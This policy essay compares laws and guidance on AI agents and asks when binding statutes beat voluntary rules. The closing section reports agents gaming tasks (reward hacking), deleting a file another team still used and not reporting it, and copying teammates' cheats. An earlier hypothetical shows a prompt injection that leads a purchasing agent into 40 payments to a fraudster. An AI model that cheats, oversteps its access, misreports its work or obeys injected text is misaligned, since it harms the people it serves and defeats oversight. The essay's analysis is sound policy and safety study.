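A provider would have to register with the FTC before its agents could use the platforms' interfaces. The June draft lets the FTC accept a provider's own statement that it complies, then gives the FTC or an approved certification body 180 days to evaluate the registration, so an agent could apparently operate for up to six months before anyone checked it. The draft also counts people who run an agent for themselves as providers, so someone using the open-source assistant OpenClaw on a large platform would have to register.

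A provider could also ask an approved private body to certify its agents. Certification would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so the FTC would have to treat the provider as compliant unless evidence showed otherwise. This would reward providers for submitting to regular checks that a small agency like the FTC could not easily do alone.

The arrangement depends on reliable certifiers. The draft bars any certifier that is owned or controlled by a single provider or platform, or that gets most of its revenue from one. But a certifier that earned a third of its income from each of three agent providers would pass this test, even though all its income would come from companies it inspects.

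The FTC could remove a provider from the register and treat violations as breaches of an FTC rule. Under the draft, it would count each affected user as a separate violation. The maximum civil penalty is more than $50,000 per violation, so an agent that misused the data of 1,000 people could in theory cost its provider over $50 million. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire the heads of independent agencies, and Goodman worries that a president could use that authority to pressure the FTC over which agents stay on the register.

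### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong?

Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The proposed law doesn't settle whether the user, hotel, platform or agent's provider should bear the cost. It also doesn't settle when an agent can legally commit its user to a purchase, or who pays if a website tricks the agent with a prompt injection.

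If the booking breached the duty to respect a user's reasonable expectations, the user could complain to the FTC, which can ask a court to order refunds when a company breaks an FTC rule. But the FTC takes up only a small share of the complaints it receives, and the June draft gives users no right to sue under the Act themselves. The hotel might also have turned away other guests and be entitled to its money. Ordinary contract and negligence rules would still govern most disputes.

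Under the June draft, federal agencies would have to form a working group on how to prevent harm to businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse or genuine mistakes. That postpones the question of who bears the losses. The bill would therefore add duties that apply to agents and platforms before any harm occurs, but leave liability largely unchanged.

The bill's immediate prospects are poor. It was still in committee when Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it in the summer, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill has not become law by then, it will lapse, and a member of the next Congress would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won control of both houses in November, which may help a Democratic bill, but the president could still veto it.

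### Other American proposals

On the same day, Warner announced a companion bill, the Secure AI Development Act, aimed at developers rather than the companies that use agents. The bill would require a secure testing environment for the most advanced models before their release, according to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). It would also create a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents, modelled on the one in aviation.

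OpenAI disclosed the same day that its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face during testing. The testing rule is relevant to such a case, but the AI AGENT Act mostly isn't, because those agents weren't visiting a shopping site for a user. Voluntary reporting is harder to defend after an incident that involved a company's own tests, because companies with the most embarrassing results have the least reason to report them. Aviation has a voluntary reporting system, but it also requires serious accidents to be reported. This bill, too, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

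States have been quicker to legislate. California bans defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy in court. In September 2025 it also passed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. Neither is a general law on agents, though both can apply to the companies behind them.

AI companies and their allies in Congress favor pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. They argue that fifty sets of rules would be costly and confusing. Opponents reply that states would be giving up protections with no federal law to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself,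 so the outcome depends on the courts or on Congress.

Warner's June draft would override state law only where state law is inconsistent with it. California's rule on the autonomy defence would probably remain in force, because it concerns what defendants may argue in court, which the draft doesn't address.

In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, the Secretary of State's office and a legal AI company, Norm Ai, have proposed a new kind of company that an AI agent would run from day to day. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that the state plans to test the "Artificial Intelligence Company" in a regulatory sandbox, a trial under close official supervision. As of late July, it was only a proposal.

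Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay, the head of Norm Ai, argue that a legal form, the Artificial Intelligence Company, would bring autonomous commerce within established law. A supplier who deals with such a company would at least know whom to sue. But owners of an ordinary company don't normally have to pay its debts. If the same rule applied here, someone could set one up with $500 in the bank, let its agent run up $50,000 in orders and leave the suppliers unpaid. The proposal would therefore need to require enough capital or insurance to cover likely losses. Otherwise compensation could be harder to get than it is now, when a court looks for the person or business behind the agent.

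### Statutes in South Korea and Japan

Two of the best-known AI statutes outside the EU cover agents only through their general rules for AI. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 with no separate rules for agents. It requires measures such as risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" AI in areas including healthcare, hiring and lending, and companies must tell people when they are using such AI or generative AI. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

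Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is even less strict. It calls for businesses to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate harmful uses, but it contains no fines and no chapter on agents. Although it is a statute, a Japanese company that ignores the government's advice on AI risks little more under the Act than a Singaporean company that ignores IMDA's guidance.

Other governments have written guidance specifically for agents. Australia and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance have issued cybersecurity advice on adopting agents, and Canada's Treasury Board has written a guide to them for government employees.

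### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Legal force | Addressee | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China: Implementation Opinions on agents | Government policy document | Mainly ministries and regulators | None of its own |
| China: notice on devices with built-in agents | Binding through an existing permit system | Makers of phones, tablets and wearables | A device that fails the checks may not get its permit |
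| China: November industry pact | Voluntary | The organisations that join | None in law |
| US: AI AGENT Act | Bill, not in force | Large platforms and providers of users' agents | If enacted, FTC penalties and removal from the register |
| US: Secure AI Development Act | Bill, not in force | Developers of the most advanced models | None unless enacted |
| Delaware: Artificial Intelligence Company | Proposal | Companies run by an agent | None; it would create a legal form |
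| California: ban on the autonomy defence | Statute | Defendants who developed, modified or used the AI | Loss of the defence, but no fine |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Statute on AI in general | AI businesses | Up to 30 million won |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act | Statute on AI in general | Government, businesses and others | None |

Larry Catá Backer, a law professor at Penn State, compares China's Opinions with thirteen other instruments in a working paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China’s Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026). The thirteen include the EU AI Act, Japan's statute, Singapore's framework, American presidential orders and documents from the UN and the African Union. Backer suggests that so many instruments appeared at nearly the same time because governments recognised that existing rules don't deal adequately with agents.

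The list is weak evidence for that because several of the instruments are about AI in general, and President Trump revoked one of them, President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, in January 2025. The Singaporean, Chinese, Canadian and Five Eyes documents are better evidence because they are specifically about agents.

Backer finds that the documents share words such as "oversight" and "accountability" but use them for different ends. In Backer's reading, the EU wants to protect fundamental rights, Singapore wants markets to work properly, and China wants modernisation directed by the state and the Communist Party. The United States combines control of its markets with national security. But Backer also suggests that the provisions themselves may differ less than the rhetoric around them.

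The provisions on human control are similar. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, China's Opinions give users the final say, the EU AI Act requires that people be able to override high-risk systems, and Warner's draft would require agents to follow their users' instructions. A company could design one purchasing agent to satisfy all four. The provisions differ much more in whether anyone can punish a company that doesn't comply.

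Backer also finds that none of the instruments adequately addresses agents doing the work of government. This matters in practice because China's Opinions encourage agents that help approve permits, review evidence and draft legal documents. The criticism is a little harsh on the EU AI Act, which classes many uses in law enforcement and the courts as high-risk, though the duties for high-risk uses don't apply yet.

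## What would change if guidance became statute?

IMDA advises organisations to define "significant checkpoints" where a person must approve what an agent does, and leaves each organisation to decide which checkpoints are significant. No court could enforce that advice as it stands. To make it law, a legislature would have to decide who owes the duty, when it begins, what satisfies it, who checks compliance, and what happens to a firm that ignores it.

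The table lists answers to those questions for six of the recommendations. It illustrates one possible draft, which no government has proposed.

| Recommendation | Who owes the duty | What triggers it | What counts as compliance | Who checks | What follows a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on what the agent may do | Deployer | The agent can make payments, change records or read personal data | The firm keeps a list of permitted tools, and software blocks everything else | The regulator, by attempting forbidden actions | An order to cut the agent's access, then a fine |
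| Agent identity | Deployer | The agent deals with another organisation | The agent presents a credential that names the firm behind it | The other organisation's software, and whoever runs the register | Other organisations may refuse the agent |
| Human approval | Deployer | A payment above a set amount, a permanent deletion, or a decision to dismiss someone | A trained person who has the evidence and the power to refuse approves the action first | An auditor, from a sample of approvals | A fine, and a court can set the decision aside |
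| Testing | Developer before sale, deployer before use | A release, or a new model, tool or permission | The agent passes published tests, and the firm keeps the results | An accredited tester | No sale or use until the agent passes |
| Logging | Deployer, or the developer if it hosts the agent | Any action through a tool | The firm keeps a record of what the agent read and did, which nobody can alter | The regulator or a court, on request | A fine, and a court may assume that a missing record would have hurt the firm's case |
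| Information to users | Deployer | The agent's first contact with a person | The person learns that they are dealing with an AI, what it may do and which human to contact | The regulator, through test conversations | A fine |

### How the six duties would work

Guidance on informing users is the easiest to convert into statute, and the EU has already made part of it law. An inspector can check compliance by starting a conversation with the agent.

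Limits also convert well into law if software enforces them, because an inspector can try a forbidden action and see whether it goes through. Deciding what the limits should be is difficult, because the tools an agent needs differ from task to task. The table leaves the list of permitted tools to the company, so a careless company could write a long one. The regulator would need the power to challenge that list.

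Legislators can also ban a particular step themselves. Under California's bill SB 903, an AI may add up the answers to a screening questionnaire but may not interpret the result, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026). The bill limits the agent's action-space for one use and doesn't require a general theory of what agents should be allowed to do.

California has also made human approval a legal duty for one kind of decision. Its "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a human "corroborate" the output, tell the worker about it afterwards and, if asked, describe the data behind the decision. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that no other US state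 has such a ban. The governor has since signed the bill (Hale, 2026, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*).

The word "corroborate" will probably cause the most argument. A manager who reads the agent's summary and clicks "agree" has approved the dismissal, but may not have checked anything independently. Courts will have to decide how much checking is enough. Unanswered requests for approval are easier to legislate for. IMDA recommends blocking the action by default if supervisors are unreachable, and a legislature could adopt that almost word for word.

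For testing, the main choice is between a duty to run tests and a duty to pass them. One of IMDA's case studies shows what a pass might involve. The property company CDL wanted to know whether its internal agent would leak information to employees who had no right to it. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested the agent using seven accounts across four business areas. It logged in with restricted accounts, asked increasingly indirect questions about off-limits areas, and compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received.

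A regulator could require every firm to run a test like this and allow no leaks. But an agent passes more easily if the tester asks gentle questions, so the regulator would have to publish the test method as well as the pass mark. Developers can train an agent to do well on a published test, though.

A legal duty to identify agents can't take effect until there is a system to register them with. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, whom Blycha and colleagues cite, observe that identity and registration systems for agents are missing. China has made a start with a national standard for connecting agents to one another, which Cao (2026) reported on in June in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*. A country that made identity compulsory before such systems were widely available would punish firms for lacking something they couldn't get.

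If logging guidance became statute, it could conflict with other legislation. IMDA doesn't want anyone to be able to delete the record of a failure. Warner's June draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026), would also require real-time records but would let users direct an agent to delete them. New Jersey's chatbot bill, A5607, would generally stop providers from keeping chat logs for more than two years (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*).

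There is good reason to keep a log of everything an agent read, because it may be the only proof of what went wrong, and good reason to delete it, because it may contain a great deal of personal information. Voluntary guidance can leave each company to resolve this conflict, but a statute has to specify which rule prevails. A sensible statute might set a fixed period for keeping logs, pause deletion once someone reports an incident, and restrict who can read the logs.

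### Recommendations that resist conversion

IMDA also recommends "adaptive governance", meaning that teams should keep up with the technology and update their approach as it changes. This is good advice, but it would make a poor legal duty because no particular event triggers it, a company never finishes doing it, and it is unclear what evidence would prove that a company had failed.

A legislature could replace the guidance with requirements that are easier to check, such as a named officer and a yearly review. But a company could hold the review and file the minutes each year without learning anything.

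A vague duty can still be enforced. Singapore's workplace safety law requires employers to take "reasonably practicable" measures, and courts apply it. Under a similar general duty in a statute on AI agents, a company that still relied on a safeguard the rest of its industry had abandoned would struggle to show that it had done what was practicable. Adaptive governance seems best treated as part of such a general duty, not as a requirement that a company could breach separately.

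Advice on attentive oversight is hard to turn into law for a different reason. The rejection rates and response times that IMDA suggests tracking are useful as long as nobody has a reason to fake them. If a statute required reviewers to spend 30 seconds on each request, they would wait 30 seconds and click approve. If it required them to reject 2% of requests, some would reject good ones to meet the quota. An auditor could instead slip a few obviously bad requests into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

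Rewording guidance as statute would not settle who decides whether to accept leftover risk. IMDA leaves that decision to each organisation, which is reasonable when the organisation is risking its own money, but less so when the agent handles other people's medical records. A statute would have to take some of these decisions away from the organisation.

Nobody can yet reliably comply with a duty to record why an agent acted. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. Goodman makes a similar point about Warner's draft, and adds that when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to the agent responsible. But she thinks a premature requirement could still work, because a law can spur technical progress if capable institutions support it. A cautious drafter could require records of actions now and authorize a regulator to require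 reasons later.

### What counts as an agent?

A statute has to define agentic AI in a way that covers an AI purchasing agent but not a payroll program that pays salaries on a fixed schedule. A loose definition would include the payroll program because it completes a task and moves money without anyone approving each payment.

One workable definition of agentic AI has two parts. An AI model must choose a series of steps during the task, and the system must be able to make payments, change records, send messages or enter contracts without a person doing it. A payroll program fails the first part because a programmer fixed its steps in advance. A chatbot that only looks things up fails the second. A customer service bot that can issue refunds will often meet both, and it seems right to include it.

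*AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that the EU deliberately left agents undefined, because a definition based on function would not need continual updates as designs changed. That works for a law about AI in general, but a statute whose duties apply only to agents has to define them.

The June draft of the AI AGENT Act defines the agents it covers as ones that a user has authorised in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Read literally, this excludes an agent that works in secret or that its user can't switch off, so none of the duties apply to it. The exclusion does little harm in Warner's bill, where the reward for meeting the definition is access to large platforms. In a safety law, the same definition would exempt the most dangerous agents, so requirements for good behaviour should go in the duties instead.

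China's experience suggests that a vague boundary can also deter firms that legislators never meant to reach. Its binding measures on human-like AI apply to "ongoing emotional interaction". Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told the newspaper 每日经济新闻 that companies struggled to judge where this begins, and that some preferred to withdraw their custom agents. Xue also blamed the cost of compliance.

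The measures exclude some services, including customer service and work assistants, but according to the Hong Kong China News Agency, these are exempt only if they involve no ongoing emotional interaction. Because the exclusion repeats that phrase, it doesn't help a company that is unsure what the phrase means. Worked examples would have been more useful, as would a way to get a binding answer from the regulator before launch.

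### Developer or deployer?

The table puts most duties on the deployer, because the deployer decides what the agent is for, gives it access and can switch it off. There are good arguments for binding the developer too. A small office can't examine a language model, and one flaw in a popular agent affects every customer who uses it. According to Nonalgorithmic, Joshua Sharfstein, a former official at the US Food and Drug Administration, notes that an agent can affect more people's health in one day than any licensed clinician can.

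Binding only the developer would not work either. Osmond and Jego argue that a developer can't foresee the steps an agent will invent. They are right about the exact steps, but a developer can still foresee that an agent with a payment card might pay the wrong person.

The simplest solution is to assign each duty to whoever controls what it covers. A statute could require the developer to supply spending limits, approval requests and logs, and the deployer to turn them on and choose sensible settings, much as car makers have to fit seat belts and drivers have to wear them. A firm that builds its own agent from a freely available model would have both sets of duties.

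This arrangement leaves some disputes unresolved. If a developer ships an agent with its spending limit switched off and mentions the setting on page 60 of the manual, the developer and the deployer each have a case against the other. The statute could settle many of these disputes by requiring safe default settings, so that any decision by the deployer to loosen them would be on record.

### Fixed numbers or general standards?

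A fixed rule, such as requiring approval for every payment above S$10,000, is easy to follow and check, but a fraudster who knows the rule can avoid it by asking for S$9,999. A single threshold also wouldn't suit both a bank and a bakery.

A general standard is harder to get around. Warner's June draft requires an agent to act with the care of an "ordinarily prudent person" in a similar position. No prudent buyer would send dozens of payments to a stranger, whatever the size of each one. But a company may learn what the standard requires only after something has gone wrong and a court has ruled on it. Until then, careful firms may spend too much on precautions, while careless ones can persuade themselves that they already comply.

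Most drafters would combine a general duty of care with a few fixed minimums. The numbers should go in regulations, which a minister can change more quickly than Parliament can amend a statute. The June draft takes roughly this approach. It would give the FTC a year to write detailed rules, and the US standards agency NIST 180 days to identify or develop technical standards, including ones for proving what a user has authorised an agent to do.

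Meeting a fixed minimum should not automatically satisfy the general duty. Otherwise the minimum becomes the most that anyone does.

### Foreign developers and downloadable agents

Singapore could write a law that applies to any agent used in Singapore, much as the EU AI Act applies to AI systems on the EU market. Enforcing it would be harder, because a foreign developer with no office or assets in Singapore may not pay a fine.

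The EU partly addresses this by requiring foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative inside the EU, so that regulators at least have someone to contact. Regulators of a large market can insist on this, but a developer might stop selling in a small one, which would leave local companies with fewer agents to choose from.

Another option is to regulate a service or device that the agent has to use. Under the June draft's registration rule, a large platform may turn away an unregistered agent wherever its developer is based. China's permits for phones with built-in agents work on the same principle. For agents that spend money, the obvious choice is to regulate the bank or card network, which a national regulator already supervises.

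Freely downloadable agents such as OpenClaw are the hardest to regulate by statute. Anyone who runs one can edit the code to remove the logs or approval requests, and the volunteers who wrote it may not have a company that can be fined. If a business uses such an agent, a statute can bind the business as the deployer. It could also bind private individuals, as the June draft would, but requiring every hobbyist to register would be unpopular and nearly impossible to enforce. Limits at the bank would catch many of the same problems, because nobody can remove them by editing the agent.

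Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to establish accountability for an agent's actions. One ties each agent to a legally responsible human. The other gives the agent legal personality and enough assets to pay a judgment, which partly resembles the Delaware proposal PYMNTS reported. Neither helps much with an anonymous agent on a foreign server, though other organisations could refuse to deal with an agent that had no named owner or assets.

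### An invented example: 40 payments to a fraudster

In a hypothetical case, a company in Singapore uses a purchasing agent built by a foreign software firm. The company has set its payment system to require a person's approval for any payment above S$10,000. A fraudster plants hidden text on a website, instructing purchasing agents to pay deposits into a certain account. The agent follows the instruction and makes four payments of S$5,000 on each of ten working days. The 40 payments total S$200,000, but none needs approval because each is below the limit.

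Suppose first that only guidance and general law apply.

**Detection.** Nobody notices the loss during the ten days. IMDA recommends alerts for unusual behaviour and for too many repeated tool calls, but lets the company choose the thresholds, and four payments a day is normal for this agent. A clerk finds it at the end of the month, when the goods haven't arrived.

**Evidence.** Companies in Singapore generally have to keep accounting records for five years, so there is proof of the payments. Proof of the hidden text exists only if the company or its supplier chose to log what the agent read, because the fraudster has probably deleted the page by now.

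**Reporting.** The company will want to call the police and its bank at once. Money laundering rules may also require someone to report the suspicious transfers. Data protection law requires companies to report serious leaks of personal data, but this agent leaked none. Nobody has to tell a regulator how the fraudster misled the agent, so other companies' agents may keep reading the same text.

**Penalty.** The fraudster has committed a crime, if the police can find them. The company faces no penalty under the framework.

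**Compensation.** The bank will reply that it received valid instructions from the company's system. The company could sue the software firm for selling an agent with a well-known weakness. Suppose their contract caps the firm's liability at one year's fees, S$18,000. Unless a court finds the cap unreasonable, the company will recover at most 9% of its loss. The firm will also argue that the company should have set better limits.

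Now suppose Singapore has passed a statute with the six duties in the table. It sets the approval threshold at S$10,000 per payment and requires companies to report any serious loss within 72 hours of discovering it.

**Detection** does not change, because the statutory threshold is the one the company was already using and all 40 payments are below it. The 72 hours begin only when the clerk finds the loss.

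Under a statute, the company has much better evidence, because the compulsory log contains the hidden text and the payments that followed. The company can show what happened without relying on the software firm's goodwill.

Reporting also improves, because the regulator learns of the attack within three days of its discovery and can warn other companies. Those warnings may save them more than this company lost.

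**Penalty.** The company would probably not be fined, because it obeyed the approval rule. If it had broken another duty, a fine would add to the S$200,000 it had just lost, and the money would go to the government. A fine could still make sense as a warning to others, especially if the agent had been spending customers' money.

The six duties don't change who bears the loss. The company's position could even get slightly worse, because the software firm could argue that it built the approval step the law required. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes the same omission in the AI AGENT Act.

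A legislature that wanted to change this would need a separate clause. One example is New Jersey's A5607, which Giella reports would make chatbot providers liable for harm to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. A similar rule for agents would make the software firm repay the S$200,000, but would also give customers less reason to set their own limits. A more balanced clause would make the developer pay if it had supplied no adequate limit, and leave the loss with the deployer if the deployer had switched the limit off.

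### Why a cumulative limit would work

The S$10,000 threshold fails under both regimes because it applies to each payment separately, while the harm comes from the total. Suppose the rule instead required a person's approval before total payments to any recipient not yet approved by a person exceeded S$10,000 over 30 days. The first two payments would go through, bringing the total to exactly S$10,000. The third would bring it to S$15,000, so the system would stop it and ask a person. If that person refused, the company would lose S$10,000 instead of S$200,000.

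The limit should cover all unapproved recipients together. If it counted each recipient separately, the fraudster could open 20 accounts and collect S$10,000 through each, for the same S$200,000 total. It should also treat a known supplier with new bank details as unapproved, because fraudsters have long changed the bank details on invoices. The fraudster could still take two payments every 30 days, but would need about 20 months to reach S$200,000, and someone would probably ask about the missing goods before then.

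The person who gets the request also needs enough information to judge it. "Approve S$5,000 for office supplies?" looks harmless, but it would be much harder to approve without question if the request also showed that this was the third payment in a day to an account nobody had checked.

Legitimate purchases would be only slightly harder to make. If the agent found a cheaper chair supplier and tried to place a S$12,000 order, someone would have to approve the supplier once. A separate monthly cap on the agent's total spending would limit the damage if an approved supplier turned out to be dishonest.

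A company can adopt such a limit today without a statute. Terminal 3's payroll agent already has a ceiling on the total it can transfer in each monthly run. But most of IMDA's examples of payment approval concern single payments, such as purchases "above a certain amount", so a company could follow them closely and still lose the S$200,000. IMDA could fix this by adding one sentence to the next version of its guidance.

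The drafter of a statute would also have to decide how to count breaches. If the company never installed the cumulative limit, 38 of the 40 payments would have gone out without the required approval. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, would set civil penalties at $20,000 per violation. At the same figure in Singapore dollars, the fine would be S$760,000 if each of the 38 payments counted as a violation, and S$20,000 if the whole episode counted as one.

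## Why might voluntary guidance fall short?

The company that lost S$200,000 to a fraudster lost its own money, so it had good reason to set a better limit on its agent. Guidance suits companies in that position. The case for a statute mostly concerns agents that put other people's money, data or computers at risk, and companies that would rather not pay to prevent the harm.

### Who wants a statute, and why

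Outsiders can't protect themselves from an agent they never chose to use. Senator Warner made this argument in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He compared mandatory testing of advanced models to safety standards for drugs and cars, and said lawmakers can't leave the matter "to the goodwill of some of these tech CEOs" (Belmore, 2026, *Warner unveils AI legislative package targeting data centers*).

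Competition can also put a careful company at a disadvantage. If one firm makes its agent wait for approval before each payment and its rival doesn't, the rival's product is faster. A law would slow both down equally. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary measures are less likely to reorganise supply chains, so even a well-meaning company may struggle with steps that depend on others. For example, a deployer can't keep full logs if none of its suppliers offer them.

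Others focus on the victims, who may be unable to prove which firm was at fault. Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, wants the EU to try again on liability after it withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview with Jahangir (2026), he discusses how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain from developer to deployer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House favours lawsuits over new rules, but that experts doubt American law covers agents that go rogue.

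Voluntary guidance gives regulators no power to demand information. A ministry can ask a company for its test results, but the company can refuse. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 30 agents, concludes that voluntary reporting seems insufficient and that governments may need to make reporting mandatory. A state with legal powers can still get poor answers, as California found when it subpoenaed OpenAI, but it can go to court over them.

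These people don't all want the same statute. Benifei is mainly concerned with who pays after harm occurs, while Warner wants duties that apply beforehand.

### When advance rules beat liability

Economists' standard comparison of liability and safety regulation uses four considerations from Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when firms know more about their own risks than a regulator does, because a firm that expects to pay for harm can choose its own precautions. It works badly when firms couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue. The fourth consideration, administrative cost, favors liability because courts get involved only after something has gone wrong, while inspectors also have to check firms that would never have harmed anyone.

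For most business agents, the first consideration favours liability, because a hotel, unlike a regulator, knows which tools its booking agent needs. But the hotel can't inspect the underlying model, and some weaknesses, such as prompt injection, are so well known that a regulator can act on them without special knowledge.

Ability to pay varies enormously. OpenAI could cover most accidents, but a two-person start-up with a popular agent could not.

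Many agents are unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, partly because they are hard to recognise. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents they studied published stable details that websites could use to identify them. Traffic from six others looked like it came from a person using Chrome. A shop whose website crashed might not know that an agent had caused it, let alone whose agent it was.

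Administrative cost is a much weaker objection to inspecting the few companies that train the most capable models than to inspecting every office that uses an agent.

The companion paper *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows why neither liability nor regulation reduces risk enough by itself. Regulators know too little, and firms give less weight to damages they may never have to pay. Using both is generally better. Voluntary guidance, which is neither liability nor regulation, can inform a firm about a risk, but it doesn't give the firm more money to pay damages or make the firm easier to sue.

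### A safeguard that doesn't pay

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company runs a booking agent that connects to the computer systems of many small hotels. Isolating those connections from one another would cost the company S$60,000 and remove a 10% chance that a malfunction spreads this year and does S$1 million of harm. The company would bear 30% of that harm, through refunds and lost customers, and the hotels and their guests would bear the rest.

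The total expected harm is 10% of S$1 million, or S$100,000, so the safeguard is worth its price. But the company's own expected loss is 10% of S$300,000, or S$30,000. If the company cares only about money, it will decline the safeguard.

Now suppose a statute requires the safeguard, and a regulator has a 20% chance of catching a company that lacks it. The company will comply if S$30,000 plus 20% of the fine is more than S$60,000, so the fine must exceed S$150,000. If the regulator had fewer staff and caught only 5% of offenders, the fine would have to exceed S$600,000.

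Making the company pay for all the harm would also work, and without any inspectors. The table shows when it stops working.

| Rule | Average cost to the company of going without the safeguard | Does it buy the safeguard? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance only | S$30,000 | No |
| A fine of S$200,000, with a 20% chance of detection | S$70,000 | Yes |
| Full liability | S$100,000 | Yes |
| Full liability, but the company has only S$500,000 | S$50,000 | No |
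| Full liability, but victims can trace the company only one time in four | S$47,500 | No |

A company with S$500,000 can't lose more than that, however much harm it does. Full liability would change its decision only if it had more than S$600,000 to lose. Victims would also have to trace the company and win at least 43% of the time. The fine works even on a company with only S$500,000, because it is much smaller than the harm and the regulator can impose it before anything goes wrong.

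But the regulator might overestimate the safeguard. If the safeguard removed only half of the risk in this company's design, it would prevent S$50,000 of expected harm at a cost of S$60,000. A statute requiring it would waste S$10,000, while a company facing full liability would not buy it.

Guidance can also change a company's decision, but only if the company bears more than 60% of the harm. Suppose it bears 70% and thinks the risk is 5%. It estimates its expected loss at S$35,000 and doesn't buy the safeguard. If it learns from IMDA's framework that the risk is really 10%, its estimate rises to S$70,000 and it buys the safeguard. A company that bears only 30% of the harm wouldn't buy it even with the same information.

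Real companies also worry about harming their reputation and provoking a future law. Together, these worries may influence them as much as a fine would, so it matters how companies have behaved when nobody could force them to comply.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang and colleagues split these into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. They averaged 17% on this, and eleven scored zero.

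A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights, and only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public. Some of the companies mostly don't develop models, so a promise about weights barely applies to them. Apple joined in July 2024 and had five months to produce evidence. The scores also can't show whether a company would have done the same things without making the commitments.

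The White House created no way to monitor whether companies kept their promises, so two years later the public still couldn't tell. Singapore's framework has the same design flaw, and companies there don't even sign it.

### What developers say about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* is more directly relevant because it covers agents that people could use at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues looked for information on eight safety topics for each of 30 agents and found none for 135 of the 240 entries. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety test results, and the researchers found no information on outside testing for 23 agents. Nine agents had published capability scores. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

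Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight topics. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent that works with very little supervision, had no published safety evaluation of its own, although security researchers had already shown it was vulnerable to prompt injection.

The researchers used public documents and didn't test the agents, so an agent with many blank entries in the Index may still be safe. A developer may also share its test results privately with a business customer. The researchers stopped collecting data on 31 December 2025, three weeks before Singapore launched its framework, so the Index can't show whether that framework has helped.

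Even so, the missing information makes the competitive problem worse. If customers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, they have no reason to pay the careful one more. A person harmed by someone else's agent has no contract that lets them ask for the results.

### How often agents cheat

Better test data arrived in December 2026. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by getting work marked as done without doing it properly, which researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

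Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and averages the results of 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of any model.

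These figures support both sides. OpenAI got down to 0.8% without a statutory limit, and Gray Swan needed no legal powers to publish the results. But a business can still build an agent on the model that cheats in most runs, and the two Google models show that a developer's name is a poor guide to how its models behave. A legal maximum of, say, 10% would burden only the worst performers, provided that developers didn't just train their models to pass the test.

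The figures may make agents that work in groups look better than they are. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if that cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% still cheated.

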